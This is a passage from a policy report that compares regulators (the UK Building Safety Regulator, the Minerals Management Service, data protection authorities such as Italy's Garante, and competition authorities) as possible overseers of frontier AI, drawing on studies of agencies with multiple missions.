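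The skills shortage made matters worse, since only about 450 inspectors with the highest qualification were available for such work nationwide. Many applications were also poor. In Hansard's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026), the chair of the Lords committee cited designs whose computer models showed smoke being blown into the fire exits, but also said that applicants often had not known what information the regulator wanted. That complaint fits HSE's habit of letting firms choose their own methods, and is probably the best evidence of mission filtering in this case.

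The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) did not neglect its new mandate. It set up the Building Safety Regulator quickly and took the safety goal seriously. The Lords committee thought it had "overcorrected" by demanding too much detail before construction could start. But the government also wanted 1.5 million new homes, and HSE's old mission gave it much more reason to worry about unsafe buildings than delayed ones.

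The shortage of inspectors and the practice of borrowing teams account for more of the delay than any lack of money. HSE's chair told MPs that it had cut £100 million from its spending since 2010 while taking on more work, according to the British Safety Council's *HSE tells MPs it has been under 'considerable' financial pressure*. But the housing ministry paid separately for building safety, and gave HSE just over £16 million for a single year of preparations. A new agency would also have faced the shortage of inspectors.

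In June 2025 the government announced new leaders and more money for the Building Safety Regulator, and a plan to take it out of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Dixon (2025), the building safety minister, said the move would give the regulator a dedicated focus, strengthen accountability and prepare for a single construction regulator, which the Grenfell inquiry had recommended. Roe told the Lords committee that building safety was one agenda item for an HSE board with huge responsibilities elsewhere. Ministers also wanted the move because HSE answered to the work and pensions department, while the housing ministry was accountable for the building program.

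The Lords committee recommended delaying the creation of a single construction regulator until the existing one met its legal deadlines. In a debate recorded in Hansard's *Building Safety Regulator (Establishment of New Body and Transfer of Functions etc.)* (2025), Lord Young of Cookham argued for delaying the move out of HSE on the same grounds. The government went ahead, and the new body took over on 27 January 2026.

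The regulator's performance has improved a great deal, but much of the improvement came before the move. In the summer of 2025, while still part of HSE, it set up an "innovation unit" that brought inspectors and engineers in-house. Between 1 September and 24 November it decided a record 40 of the older new-build applications. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) reported that in the 12 weeks to 25 February, most of which fell before the move, the median approval time was 39 weeks under the old process and 18 weeks in the innovation unit.

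Waiting times have barely changed since then. The Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) records a median approval time of 20 weeks for new buildings in the 12 weeks to 1 November 2026. For repairs such as replacing cladding, the median decision took 44 weeks in November 2025 and 32 weeks a year later, but the median for approvals had already reached 31 weeks by February 2026. Decisions on both types of work still take far longer than the legal limits.

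Approval rates rose after the move. The regulator approved about half of the repair applications it decided in the winter and 93 percent of those it decided in the autumn. The rise could be due to better guidance and better applications or to more lenient decisions, so it doesn't show whether the buildings are safer.

Hyman and Kovacic observe that legislatures usually take a function away from an agency after a perceived catastrophic failure, but sometimes do so because the agency has served as an incubator for it. For example, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced the first national securities law until the SEC opened. British ministers described HSE in similar terms, thanking it for its early leadership. That description is generous given the delays, but HSE did hand over a working regulator with a repaired process. A new body starting from nothing in 2022 might not have had either.

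The repair consisted mainly of new leaders and experts whom the regulator could assign directly to cases. An AI overseer that had to approve models before release would also depend on a small pool of specialists, many of whom already work for AI companies. If it had to borrow them case by case, moving the overseer to another department would not speed up its approvals much.

### Criteria for matching tasks to agencies

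Hyman and Kovacic, law professors who had both worked at the FTC, drew up seven criteria for judging whether an agency suits a task. They call the criteria "squishy" and interrelated. The table applies them to the Fed's mortgage mandate, which Hyman and Kovacic did not score.

| Criterion | Question | The Fed's mortgage mandate, 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy coherence | Do the agency's tasks share aims, methods or clients? | Weak: setting interest rates has little in common with judging loan terms |
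| Branding and credibility | Does the task fit the agency's reputation? | Weak: outsiders knew the Fed for monetary policy and sound banks |
| Capacity and capability | Does it have the people, money and powers? | Strong: ample money, expert economists and broad legal power |
| Resilience | Will the arrangement survive new technology and new kinds of firm? | Strong: the Fed could write rules for every type of mortgage lender |
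| Cohesion | Will the agency's units work together? | Mixed: consumer protection had its own division, under governors with other priorities |
| Collateral effects | How will the choice affect other agencies? | Poor: no other agency could write the broad rule if the Fed did not |
| Political implications | Who will support the work, and who will fight it? | Mixed: consumer advocates wanted strict rules and many lenders did not |

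Hyman and Kovacic think the best predictors of long-term success are political support, coherence and capacity, in that order. The Fed was strongest on capacity, the least important of the three, and its resources did not save the mandate. An existing regulator's lawyers, budget and established powers count as capacity. On this ranking, a legislature should first ask whether anyone with influence will insist that the agency work to prevent catastrophes, and whether its other work has anything in common with that job.

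The CFPB did much better on coherence, since all its duties concerned consumers and their money. Hyman and Kovacic rated its placement inside the Fed lower because the Fed's work was so different. They also warned that staff who saw misconduct all day might come to "shoot first, ask questions later". The FTC guards against this by having both economists and case handlers advise its commissioners on whether to act.

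Separating consumer protection from bank supervision has another drawback. A rule that protects borrowers can reduce a bank's profits and, in a bad year, threaten its solvency. If one agency has both duties, its head can weigh them against each other, though perhaps out of public view. If Congress splits the duties between two agencies, each may pursue its own goal too far, and someone else has to settle their disputes. Congress gave part of that role to the council that can set aside the bureau's rules.

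The criteria are useful as a checklist but poor as a measure, because Hyman and Kovacic do not know whether strength on one can make up for weakness on another, and anyone who rates the Fed today already knows the outcome. Their emphasis on political support has held up well, however. In February 2025 the CFPB's acting director, whom President Donald Trump had just appointed, ordered its staff to stop almost all work, even though the bureau still had its clear mission and separate source of money.

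## Do comparisons across many agencies confirm the pattern?

Researchers studied the Federal Reserve's mortgage record and the delays in British building safety because something had gone wrong. A test of whether agencies with several missions generally do worse must also include agencies without publicized failures. In *Structured to Fail?* (2012), the public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan did this for 144 US federal agencies, using grades that the White House budget office had given to nearly every federal program between 2002 and 2008.

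### Scores for 144 agencies

The grades came from the Program Assessment Rating Tool, a project of President George W. Bush's administration. Budget examiners scored each program with help from the agency that ran it, and half the grade depended on whether the program met its goals. Carrigan used only that half. He averaged each agency's program scores, giving more weight to better-funded programs, and sorted the agencies by whether they ran regulatory programs, other programs (such as grants, loans or public services) or both.

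| Type of agency | Number | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only regulatory programs | 11 | 63.3 |
| No regulatory programs | 95 | 56.2 |
| Both | 38 | 47.9 |

Agencies with both kinds of program scored about 9 points lower than the rest. The gap was about 9.5 points, a fifth of the mixed agencies' average score, when Carrigan controlled for funding and for how liberal or conservative experts considered each agency. It was the same size when he controlled for funding and compared agencies only within the same department.

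The true gap, however, could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 17 points. Scores also varied widely within each group. If they roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen mixed agency would still outscore a randomly chosen agency from the other group more than a third of the time.

Some of the details fit badly with the idea that agencies sacrifice regulation to their other work. The mixed agencies did about equally poorly on both, averaging 49.0 for regulatory programs and 48.2 for the others. Their scores also followed no clear pattern as regulation took up more of the budget, although one might expect the conflict to be worst where the two missions were closest in size. Combining different kinds of work doesn't seem to be the problem in itself either. Carrigan tested six other kinds of program, and only one, services that federal employees provide directly, was associated with a significantly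 lower score when an agency combined it with other work.

The grades are open to doubt. When two agencies were as far apart politically as the Interior and Labor Departments, the conservative one scored about 11 points higher, which is more than the gap Carrigan was trying to explain. Lavertu, Lewis and Moynihan (2011) found that managers in agencies associated with liberal programs were more likely to call the ratings a burden on their time and resources. Carrigan's controls should remove much of this bias. But as a review from the Cato Institute points out, a heavy-handed regulator that efficiently ruined an industry might still have scored well, and the controls can't fix that.

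### Conflict and coordination

Staff confusion about which of several missions matters, a common explanation for poor results, accounts for little of the performance gap by one survey measure. In government surveys from 2006 and 2008, 29 percent of employees at the mixed agencies were sure they understood how their jobs served the agency's aims, compared with 32 percent elsewhere. Allowing for this difference reduced the gap by only 14 percent, and by almost nothing in comparisons within departments.

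The kind of conflict between an agency's missions may matter more than the number of missions. Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programs performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or firms. Staff in that position were less certain about their agency's priorities, which helps explain the poor results. An agency faces this conflict if it subsidizes and fines the same industry, but not if its two missions are lending to farmers and inspecting hospitals.

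Carrigan's formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) shows why lawmakers can make things worse by splitting the agency. Goals may conflict even though the tasks that serve them depend on each other. A single agency has less clear priorities, but separate agencies find it harder to coordinate those tasks.

A much simpler calculation, again with invented numbers, illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a job consists of two tasks, and the results of the first must be passed correctly to whoever does the second. Two separate agencies each do their own task well 90 percent of the time but botch the handover 30 percent of the time. Everything goes right in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 57 percent of cases. A combined agency does each task well only 80 percent of the time but botches just 5 percent of handovers, so it succeeds in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 61 percent of cases, despite being worse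 at both tasks. If the separate agencies could cut botched handovers to 10 percent, they would succeed about 73 percent of the time and outperform the combined agency.

In Carrigan's model, unlike Ting's, structure affects results even when the agency and its overseers want the same things. The model also implies that if an agency is wrong about which goal politicians value more, some uncertainty can help, presumably because the agency then won't put all its effort into the wrong goal.

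### The Minerals Management Service

Carrigan's main case is the Minerals Management Service, an Interior Department agency with about 1,600 staff. It leased offshore areas to oil companies, regulated the safety of their drilling and collected the government's revenue from oil and gas. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico.

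The standard explanation is that an agency that made money from drilling had little reason to slow it down. The Associated Press (2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties accused the agency of lax oversight and cozy ties with industry. In 2008, the department's inspector general had reported that employees accepted gifts from energy companies and had sex with those companies' staff. A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar said the agency had "three distinct and conflicting missions" and announced that he would divide it.

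The agency existed, however, because an earlier division of duties had failed. Until 1982, one Interior bureau ran offshore lease sales while another supervised the leases and collected the revenue. Oil companies underpaid by several hundred million dollars a year, and a House committee complained of "neglect, duplication, and turf wars" between the bureaus.

The agency's founders also separated revenue collection from drilling oversight. Most of the financial staff worked near Denver, and most of the engineers and inspectors worked in Louisiana. In *Structuring Regulators*, a research review, Carrigan and Poole (2015) argue that physical distance, staff backgrounds and shared systems can reinforce or undermine an agency's formal structure. In this case, these factors kept the two missions so separate that the drilling side sometimes failed to pass corrected production figures to the revenue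 side.

Carrigan doubts that revenue collection weakened safety regulation. If the agency had been neglecting safety for the sake of revenue, one would expect it to have collected revenue well. But he argued that the notorious misconduct took place largely in the revenue unit, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011). Congress was also much less happy with the revenue side. Between 1986 and 2009, its auditors wrote 34 reports mainly about revenue collection and seven mainly about offshore energy.

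That argument is persuasive but incomplete. In 2010 the inspector general reported that staff in a Louisiana office overseeing drilling had also accepted meals, sports tickets and hunting trips from oil companies. Between 1983 and 1997, the budget for safety regulation fell by 24 percent in real terms while the number of revenue staff grew by 48 percent. Carrigan thinks Congress was paying to repair revenue collection, but safety regulation may have lost money partly because it shared an agency with a failing revenue service.

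Carrigan is less confident that leasing did no harm. Leasing and safety staff worked closely together, and he accepts that this made it easier for leasing to take priority over safety. But he blames political pressure more than the agency's structure. In 1995 Congress waived government royalties on many deep-water leases to encourage drilling. In *Reform in Real Time*, Carrigan counts 22 congressional hearings between 1982 and 1995 at which the agency's staff testified and regulation was a substantial topic, but only one in the next 14 years. Less than three weeks before the explosion, President Barack Obama said that oil rigs "generally don't cause spills".

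The record seemed to support him, since offshore operations had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the previous 35 years. But the 2010 well then released 40 times as much in three months. A separate safety agency would have faced the same politicians and the same reassuring record, although it would not have had leasing targets of its own.

### Did separation help?

By October 2011 the Interior Department had replaced the Minerals Management Service with three bodies, one each for leasing, safety and revenue. Carrigan finds that this did little to change how their staff worked together. The department also issued new rules on well design, blowout preventers and safety management, and the White House requested 36 percent more budget authority than it had originally planned. Even if drilling has become safer, it would be hard to tell how much the split contributed.

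In July 2026 the Department of the Interior partly reversed the split. Its order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, merged leasing and safety again but left revenue collection separate. According to the order, having separate bureaus led to duplicate managers and computer systems, and reviews traced the 2010 disaster mainly to failures by companies. The order is not a neutral assessment, because it also says that the merger will advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

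Senior Democrats have asked Congress's auditors to investigate whether the merger will weaken oversight, according to *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Office of Rep. Jared Huffman, 2026). *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reports that both bureaus had already lost scores of staff. Those losses will make the merger's effect difficult to isolate.

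Congress made a more thorough attempt to separate promotion from safety when it abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. The commission had both developed and regulated civilian nuclear power, and critics said it played down safety problems to help the industry. In January 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and a separate agency took over research and development.

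The new regulator inherited much of its staff from the old one. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional outlook had survived and that the regulator was preoccupied with licensing plants. Later critics complained instead that a regulator with no stake in nuclear power was too cautious. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear technology. Separation may well have changed the regulator's priorities eventually, but it had not done so within four years.

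Congress tried a smaller change at the Federal Aviation Administration. The agency's founding law of 1958 required it to promote civil aviation as well as keep it safe. After a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing 110 people, Congress removed the duty to promote the industry. The agency kept the same staff and tasks. Fatal airline accidents became much rarer over the next decade, but a joint safety program with airlines and manufacturers, begun in the late 1990s, probably accounts for much of the decline.

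The agency still relied on the aircraft industry's expertise and let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's planes. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee found the agency's oversight grossly inadequate. A legislature can easily remove a regulator's duty to promote an industry, but doing so doesn't give the regulator its own engineers.

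All three reforms followed disasters or years of criticism. Disasters are rare, so the years after one will usually look better whatever the legislature does. A decade without another disaster is therefore weak evidence that a reorganization worked.

### Agencies that took on unfamiliar work

Some agencies have taken on mandates that seemed foreign to them. The best-known study is *Can Organizations Change?* (1979), by the political scientists Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber, about the US Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps built dams, levees and harbors, and environmentalists regarded it as an enemy. From 1970 a new law required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects beforehand. Mazmanian and Nienaber found considerable but uneven change in the Corps's goals, organization, projects and openness to the public in making decisions. The Corps hired environmental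 specialists, consulted the public earlier and altered or dropped some projects.

The law helped because opponents could sue to stop a project if the Corps had not studied its effects properly. The Corps wanted to build, so it had to do the environmental work first. But its old mission remained strong. In 2000 an Army investigation found that Corps officials had manipulated an economic study to justify larger locks on the upper Mississippi.

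The US Secret Service changed even more. The Treasury created it in 1865 to catch counterfeiters, and it took on full-time protection of the president after an assassin killed William McKinley in 1901. Few people now associate it with counterfeit money. Protecting the president had little in common with the agency's original work, but any failure would be obvious, and no president was likely to let protection become a side task.

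Sharon Gilad, a scholar of public administration, offers a way to reconcile such cases with the record of neglect. In *Political Pressures, Organizational Identity, and Attention to Tasks*, a 2015 article on financial regulators before the 2008 crisis, Gilad argues that an agency's response to outside pressure depends partly on its sense of identity. This would fit both the Coast Guard, an armed service that turned to guarding ports within a day, and the Federal Reserve, which barely responded to years of complaints about mortgages. But Gilad presents the financial cases as illustrations, so they show how identity could direct an agency's attention, not how often it does.

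### Why the evidence on cause is weak

Scholars rely on documents from investigations, which tend to follow failures, so they have less evidence about agencies with several missions that ran without trouble. Carrigan's statistics avoid this problem by including almost every kind of federal agency, but they have another one because legislatures don't assign tasks at random.

Lawmakers may combine missions because the tasks are hard to separate, as they did with offshore leasing and safety. Such work might go badly under any arrangement, which Carrigan suggests could explain part of the gap. Some scholars also argue that lawmakers deliberately give agencies awkward structures to limit what they can do. A program with powerful opponents might then end up in a mixed agency and perform poorly because of that opposition rather than the mix of missions.

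Selection could also hide some of the harm. If politicians break up the worst mixed agencies, only the better ones remain to be compared. Carrigan emphasizes this possibility and concludes that the true penalty is probably at least as large as the estimate. That seems too confident, because task difficulty and political opposition would make the penalty look larger than it is.

A better test would compare the same work before and after a legislature moved it to another agency for reasons unrelated to performance. Such moves are rare. The offshore tasks changed hands in 1982, 2010–11 and 2026, but each change came with new priorities, money or rules.

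### How far the findings transfer to AI

The 9.5-point figure doesn't apply to every existing regulator that might take on frontier AI. Carrigan counted an agency as mixed only if it combined regulation with non-regulatory work. A bank regulator that also began to regulate AI companies would still have only regulatory programs, so it would belong to the group with the highest scores. The comparison is more relevant to a commerce department that promotes the AI industry, funds its research and regulates it. The 2018 findings suggest that it matters whether any part of such a department would have to help the companies it restrains.

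The scores are also a poor measure of how well agencies prevent catastrophes, because they record whether programs met their stated goals, and most of those goals had nothing to do with preventing rare disasters. The drilling side of the Minerals Management Service won awards and general political approval until 2010. An AI overseer could likewise spend years meeting its targets for reports received and models tested while missing a catastrophic risk.

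The lesson about coordination probably transfers better to AI, because it is about how tasks depend on each other. People who design tests for dangerous capabilities need to know what happened when others used those tests, and people who handle incidents need to tell the testers what to look for next. Splitting these tasks between agencies would create handovers in a field where models change within months. Promoting AI exports doesn't depend on safety testing in the same way, so a government could move export promotion to another agency with much less disruption.

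## Would a data protection authority suit the job?

Carrigan's findings suggest that an agency does worse when it must both support and restrain the same companies. A data protection authority largely avoids that conflict because its job is to protect people rather than to help the technology industry grow. It enforces the law on how organizations collect, store and use personal information. In the European Union, that law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018.

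### Why these authorities were early candidates

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no EU country had a working AI regulator, but each had a data protection authority. OpenAI had trained its models partly on text from the web, which is full of information about identifiable people, so the authorities could act without waiting for a new law. They can demand documents, enter premises, order a company to stop using data, and impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

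EU law forbids ministers from instructing data protection authorities, which matters when the organization under investigation is part of the government. The authorities also have experience with automated decisions. In 2021 the Dutch authority fined the national tax administration €2.75 million, partly because a system that scored childcare benefit claims for risk used applicants' nationality.

Their technical staff was a weaker qualification. France's authority, one of the largest, set up an AI department in January 2023 with five people.

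### What the European authorities asked for

The EU's AI Act requires each member state to name market surveillance authorities, which check that AI systems on sale or in use comply with the law. In July 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, asked governments to give those authorities part of this work. According to Agence Europe's *EDPB encourages Member States to use their data protection authorities*, the board argued that the data protection authorities "already have experience and expertise" in how AI affects fundamental rights.

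In January 2026, the board returned to the subject in a joint opinion with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The European Commission had proposed amendments that would give its AI Office sole responsibility for some systems built on general-purpose models. The two bodies replied that data protection authorities "must maintain a central role" wherever AI systems process personal data (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also wanted a clear boundary around the AI Office's role and an observer's seat for the board on the committee that coordinates the AI Act, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation*.

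An agency's account of its own suitability should be discounted somewhat, but the two bodies' claim to experience with rights is sound, though narrow. They did not claim to know anything about pathogens, cyber weapons or loss of control. The national role also would not have included the most capable models, which the Commission oversees.

The obvious objection to giving a data protection authority the whole job is its lack of scientific expertise, which money could partly fix. The conflict between privacy and safety would be harder to fix. A developer that wants to catch someone planning a biological attack may need to keep conversations, compare them across accounts and check users' identities. Data protection law requires companies to collect no more data than they need and to delete it when they have finished with it. The law allows exceptions for security, but a privacy authority deciding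 how wide they should be would start with a strong commitment to privacy. A security agency would have the opposite bias, which is a reason to make the two consult each other whichever of them leads.

### National choices

Governments have responded very differently to the EDPB's request. The table also includes Brazil, which isn't bound by the AI Act but has a comparable bill.

| Country | Lead body | Role of the data protection authority | Legal basis |
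|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Data protection authority and digital infrastructure inspectorate, jointly | Banned practices, transparency and most sensitive uses | Draft law, 2026 |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency | Keeps its existing powers over personal data | Law in force since 29 July 2026 |
| Spain | A specialized AI agency | Some biometric and border uses | Agency created in 2023; draft law on the division of tasks, 2025 |
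| Italy | Cybersecurity agency and digital agency | Keeps its existing powers over personal data | Law in force since October 2025 |
| Brazil | Data protection authority | Coordinates the sector regulators and covers the gaps between them | Bill passed by the Senate in December 2024 |

The Dutch plan comes closest to what the board wanted. The data protection authority would oversee AI used in recruitment, education, public benefits, policing and migration, according to a chart in *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026), a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. But ten existing authorities would share oversight overall, according to the law firm De Clercq. Members of the liberal party D66 in the Tweede Kamer have asked the government how it will make them all apply the law consistently.

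Germany gave the job to the regulator of its telecommunications, energy, post and rail networks. The agency's own announcement, Bundesnetzagentur (2026), describes a hybrid in which established supervisors such as the financial regulator keep their sectors, so companies can continue dealing with people they know. The network agency coordinates these supervisors and covers areas that had no regulator.

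For AI in policing, migration and justice, the AI Act requires oversight by either a data protection authority or an equally independent body. Germany met this condition by creating a chamber inside its network agency. Under the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), the chamber takes no instructions and reports to parliament every year. However, its three members are the agency's own president and vice-presidents, so the law protects it from ministers but not from the agency's other priorities.

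The same law is much weaker where tax offices use AI. The agency may enforce the AI Act against federal tax authorities only if the finance ministry agrees, and if the two can't agree in time, the ministry takes over the case. Data protection authorities are independent precisely to prevent that kind of arrangement.

Brazil's bill would go further than any of the European plans. The country's data protection authority would regulate any area without a sector regulator, which would presumably include general-purpose models. In July 2024 the authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts, then lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to give users more information and an easier way to object. These were remedies under data protection law, so they are weak evidence of how the authority would handle a broader mandate.

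### The order against ChatGPT

Italy passed over its data protection authority, the Garante, even though the Garante was the first regulator in Europe to act against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations, and may have exposed names, email addresses and parts of payment card details. The Garante opened an investigation on its own initiative after reading press reports. Ten days after the leak, its president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI withdrew the service there.

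The Garante later set out its grounds in full in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for using the data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people, which breached the rule that personal data must be accurate. Although its terms excluded children under 13, OpenAI did not check users' ages, so children might see answers unsuited to their development.

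After a video call with the company's leaders, the Garante listed nine conditions in the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by the end of the month:

- publish a notice explaining how it used data for training, including data about people who had never used ChatGPT
- give those people a way to object
- let people correct false information about them or, if that was technically impossible, have it erased
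- show users the notice before they signed up
- stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training
- let users opt out of training
- ask users' ages before letting them back in

The other two were an age-verification plan, due in May, and an advertising campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet to tell the public about all this.

OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the first seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. The company had added notices, objection forms and an age check, though it was still researching how to correct false statements. The regulator had obtained these changes in a month under an old statute, without a specialized AI law. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is otherwise skeptical about the authorities' record, but it credits the order with concrete changes to a product that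 hundreds of millions of people used.

### The fine and the court

The formal case took much longer. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6 percent of its 2023 revenue. Of that, €9 million was for the failures over transparency, legal basis and age checks, and €320,000 was for not telling the Garante about the leak, which might have affected 440 Italian users. The remaining €5.68 million, more than a third of the total, was for mishandling the advertising campaign. OpenAI had placed newspaper notices and arranged an interview with its technology chief without first agreeing the content with the Garante.

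These proportions suggest how a privacy regulator ranks harms. Informing the public about its rights is a central aim of data protection law, and the Garante treated a poor information campaign as far more serious than the leak. But the leak was small, OpenAI fixed it quickly, and ignoring a regulator's direct order is serious in any field.

The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the entire decision on 18 March 2026, nearly three years after the leak. The court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, that the Garante was the wrong authority.

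Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that operates across borders answers mainly to the authority of the country where it has its main EU base. OpenAI had no such base when it launched ChatGPT, so any national authority could act. But in February 2024, a few weeks after the Garante had sent OpenAI its formal charges, the Irish authority recognized OpenAI's new Dublin subsidiary as its EU base. The Garante sent Ireland the complaint about false statements, which it considered a continuing breach, and kept the breaches it considered finished. The court found no legal basis for that distinction and held that the Garante should have sent Ireland every case still open when the subsidiary was recognized.

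Lawyers disagree about what happens next. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), presumes that the Irish authority will take up the allegations. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, argues that Ireland probably has no power over conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish base, in which case nobody can punish it. The court did not resolve this. If the second view is right, an AI company can launch first and then escape all investigations by opening an EU office once they begin.

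The ruling concerns jurisdiction, so more AI expertise at the Garante would not have changed the outcome. It is mainly an argument against relying on many national authorities to supervise a few global frontier AI companies.

### The ban on DeepSeek

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days in January 2025. On 28 January it asked the two companies behind the service what personal data they collected, from where and on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied the next day that they had no plans to enter the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores, and did not consider themselves subject to EU law. On 30 January the Garante banned them from processing the data of people in Italy.

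The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists DeepSeek's breaches. The company had not cooperated properly, specified a legal basis for each use of data, or appointed a representative in the EU. Its privacy policy was incomplete and existed only in English, and the company stored the data in China without the required safeguards.

The ban applied to a service that handled Italians' data, but not to the model itself, which DeepSeek had published for anyone to download. A person in Milan could still run a copy on a private computer and ask it for help with a cyberattack, and no personal data would reach China. That outcome would satisfy an overseer concerned with privacy, but not one concerned with catastrophic risk, because the ban would have removed the only version that the company could still monitor.

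### Fast orders and slow decisions

Both Italian cases began with an emergency order within days, but final decisions are much rarer. In 2023, authorities in Spain, Poland, France and Germany also began looking into ChatGPT, and the EDPB set up a task force. By March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum, none of these authorities had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, so the annulled Italian fine was the only final decision in Europe.

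The authorities are active, but their large fines may not survive in court. The board's report for 2025, which the law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) summarizes, records 414 new cross-border cases, 572 final decisions and about €1.16 billion in fines. In March 2026 a Luxembourg court annulled a 2021 fine on Amazon of €746 million, almost two-thirds of the total for 2025. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

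Threats to interrupt a company's plans have worked better than fines. Ireland's authority persuaded Meta in June 2024 to pause training on Europeans' public posts, and Meta resumed almost a year later with better notices and more safeguards. In August 2024 the same authority went to court to stop X from using posts to train its chatbot Grok, and X gave up the practice within weeks. An emergency power to pause a release would probably also be more useful to an overseer of frontier AI than a large fine years later.

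Capacity is another constraint. In 2025, the Garante Privacy responded to 4,288 formal complaints and 145,846 other reports, received 2,415 data breach notices, and carried out 130 inspections, according to its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). The reports alone come to about 400 a day. Unwanted telephone marketing has been among the Garante's biggest tasks for a decade.

The law also favors this everyday work. Under the GDPR, people can take an authority to court if it doesn't handle their complaint or tell them about its progress within three months. Nobody could sue it in the same way for failing to examine a model that might help someone make a pathogen. If a legislature added catastrophic risk to such an authority's duties without separate staff and money, the authority would probably put complaints first.

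### Limited powers or institutional habit?

None of the Garante's grounds against OpenAI or DeepSeek concerned biological, chemical or cyber weapons, or loss of control, and the GDPR gave it no power over those dangers. A data protection authority can punish a company for leaking a conversation in which its chatbot gave someone accurate instructions for growing a dangerous virus, but the instructions themselves need not breach data protection law. Because the Garante had no new mandate to neglect or reinterpret, the Italian cases aren't evidence of mission filtering and can't show what it would have done with such a mandate.

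The Garante's AI cases show that it stretched its old mandate. Protecting children from unsuitable answers is only loosely a matter of data. In 2025 the Garante also acted against Clothoff, an app that generates fake nude images of real people, and warned an Italian start-up about software that used AI to estimate workers' stress from their chat messages. In each case it dealt with an unfamiliar use of AI, but always to protect identifiable people from misuse of information about them. The GDPR covers such misuse and the staff are trained to deal with it, so either the law or their training could explain the pattern.

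In February 2026 the Dutch authority warned of major security risks from AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to a government answer to the Tweede Kamer (2026). This is a small hint that habit doesn't fully determine which risks the authority addresses. The warning was still close to its usual work, though, because such agents can act on a user's own computer, where they may reach plenty of personal data.

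A new statute would remove the legal limits on a data protection authority's work, making it easier to see whether habit also narrows its focus. The AI Act will soon provide something like that test, because its rules for sensitive uses cover accuracy, technical robustness and cybersecurity as well as data. If the Dutch plan becomes law, a privacy authority will enforce those rules in the Netherlands while a network regulator enforces the same ones in Germany. If the two agencies have similar budgets and oversee similar companies, but the Dutch mainly pursue misuse of data and the Germans mainly pursue technical faults, their founding missions would be a likely reason. A Bundestag committee added a clause requiring a first review of the German arrangement within 18 months of the law taking effect, so the first evidence could arrive by January 2028.

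## Would a competition or consumer protection authority suit the job?

Competition and consumer protection authorities enforce much broader laws than data protection authorities do, and these apply to almost any business. A competition authority tries to keep markets open enough that new or smaller companies have a fair chance of winning customers from the biggest ones. A consumer protection authority tries to stop businesses from deceiving their customers or treating them unfairly. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) do both.

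### What each mission can reach

A competition authority can examine an AI company's mergers, its exclusive contracts and its control over things that rivals need. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. Its report a year later warned that such deals could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers and make switching providers expensive, according to White & Case's *Eyes on AI*.

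A competition authority checks whether companies compete fairly, which doesn't depend on how dangerous their models are. If five companies competed fairly to sell models that help people make pathogens, the authority would have no reason to object. Competition may even add to the danger. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that commercial pressure could cause a "race to the bottom on safety".

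Consumer protection law comes closer to addressing the problem, because it covers what a company says about its product and how the product affects people. The table roughly shows how much each kind of law covers in the United States.

| Situation | Competition law | Consumer protection law |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company denies computing power to a rival AI developer | Often | Rarely |
| A developer advertises a safety test that it never ran | Rarely | Yes, as deception |
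| A chatbot on sale harms children who use it | No | Possibly, as an unfair practice |
| An unreleased model breaks into other people's websites | No | Uncertain |
| A developer uses a dangerous model only internally and has promised nothing about it | No | Probably not, until it hurts someone |

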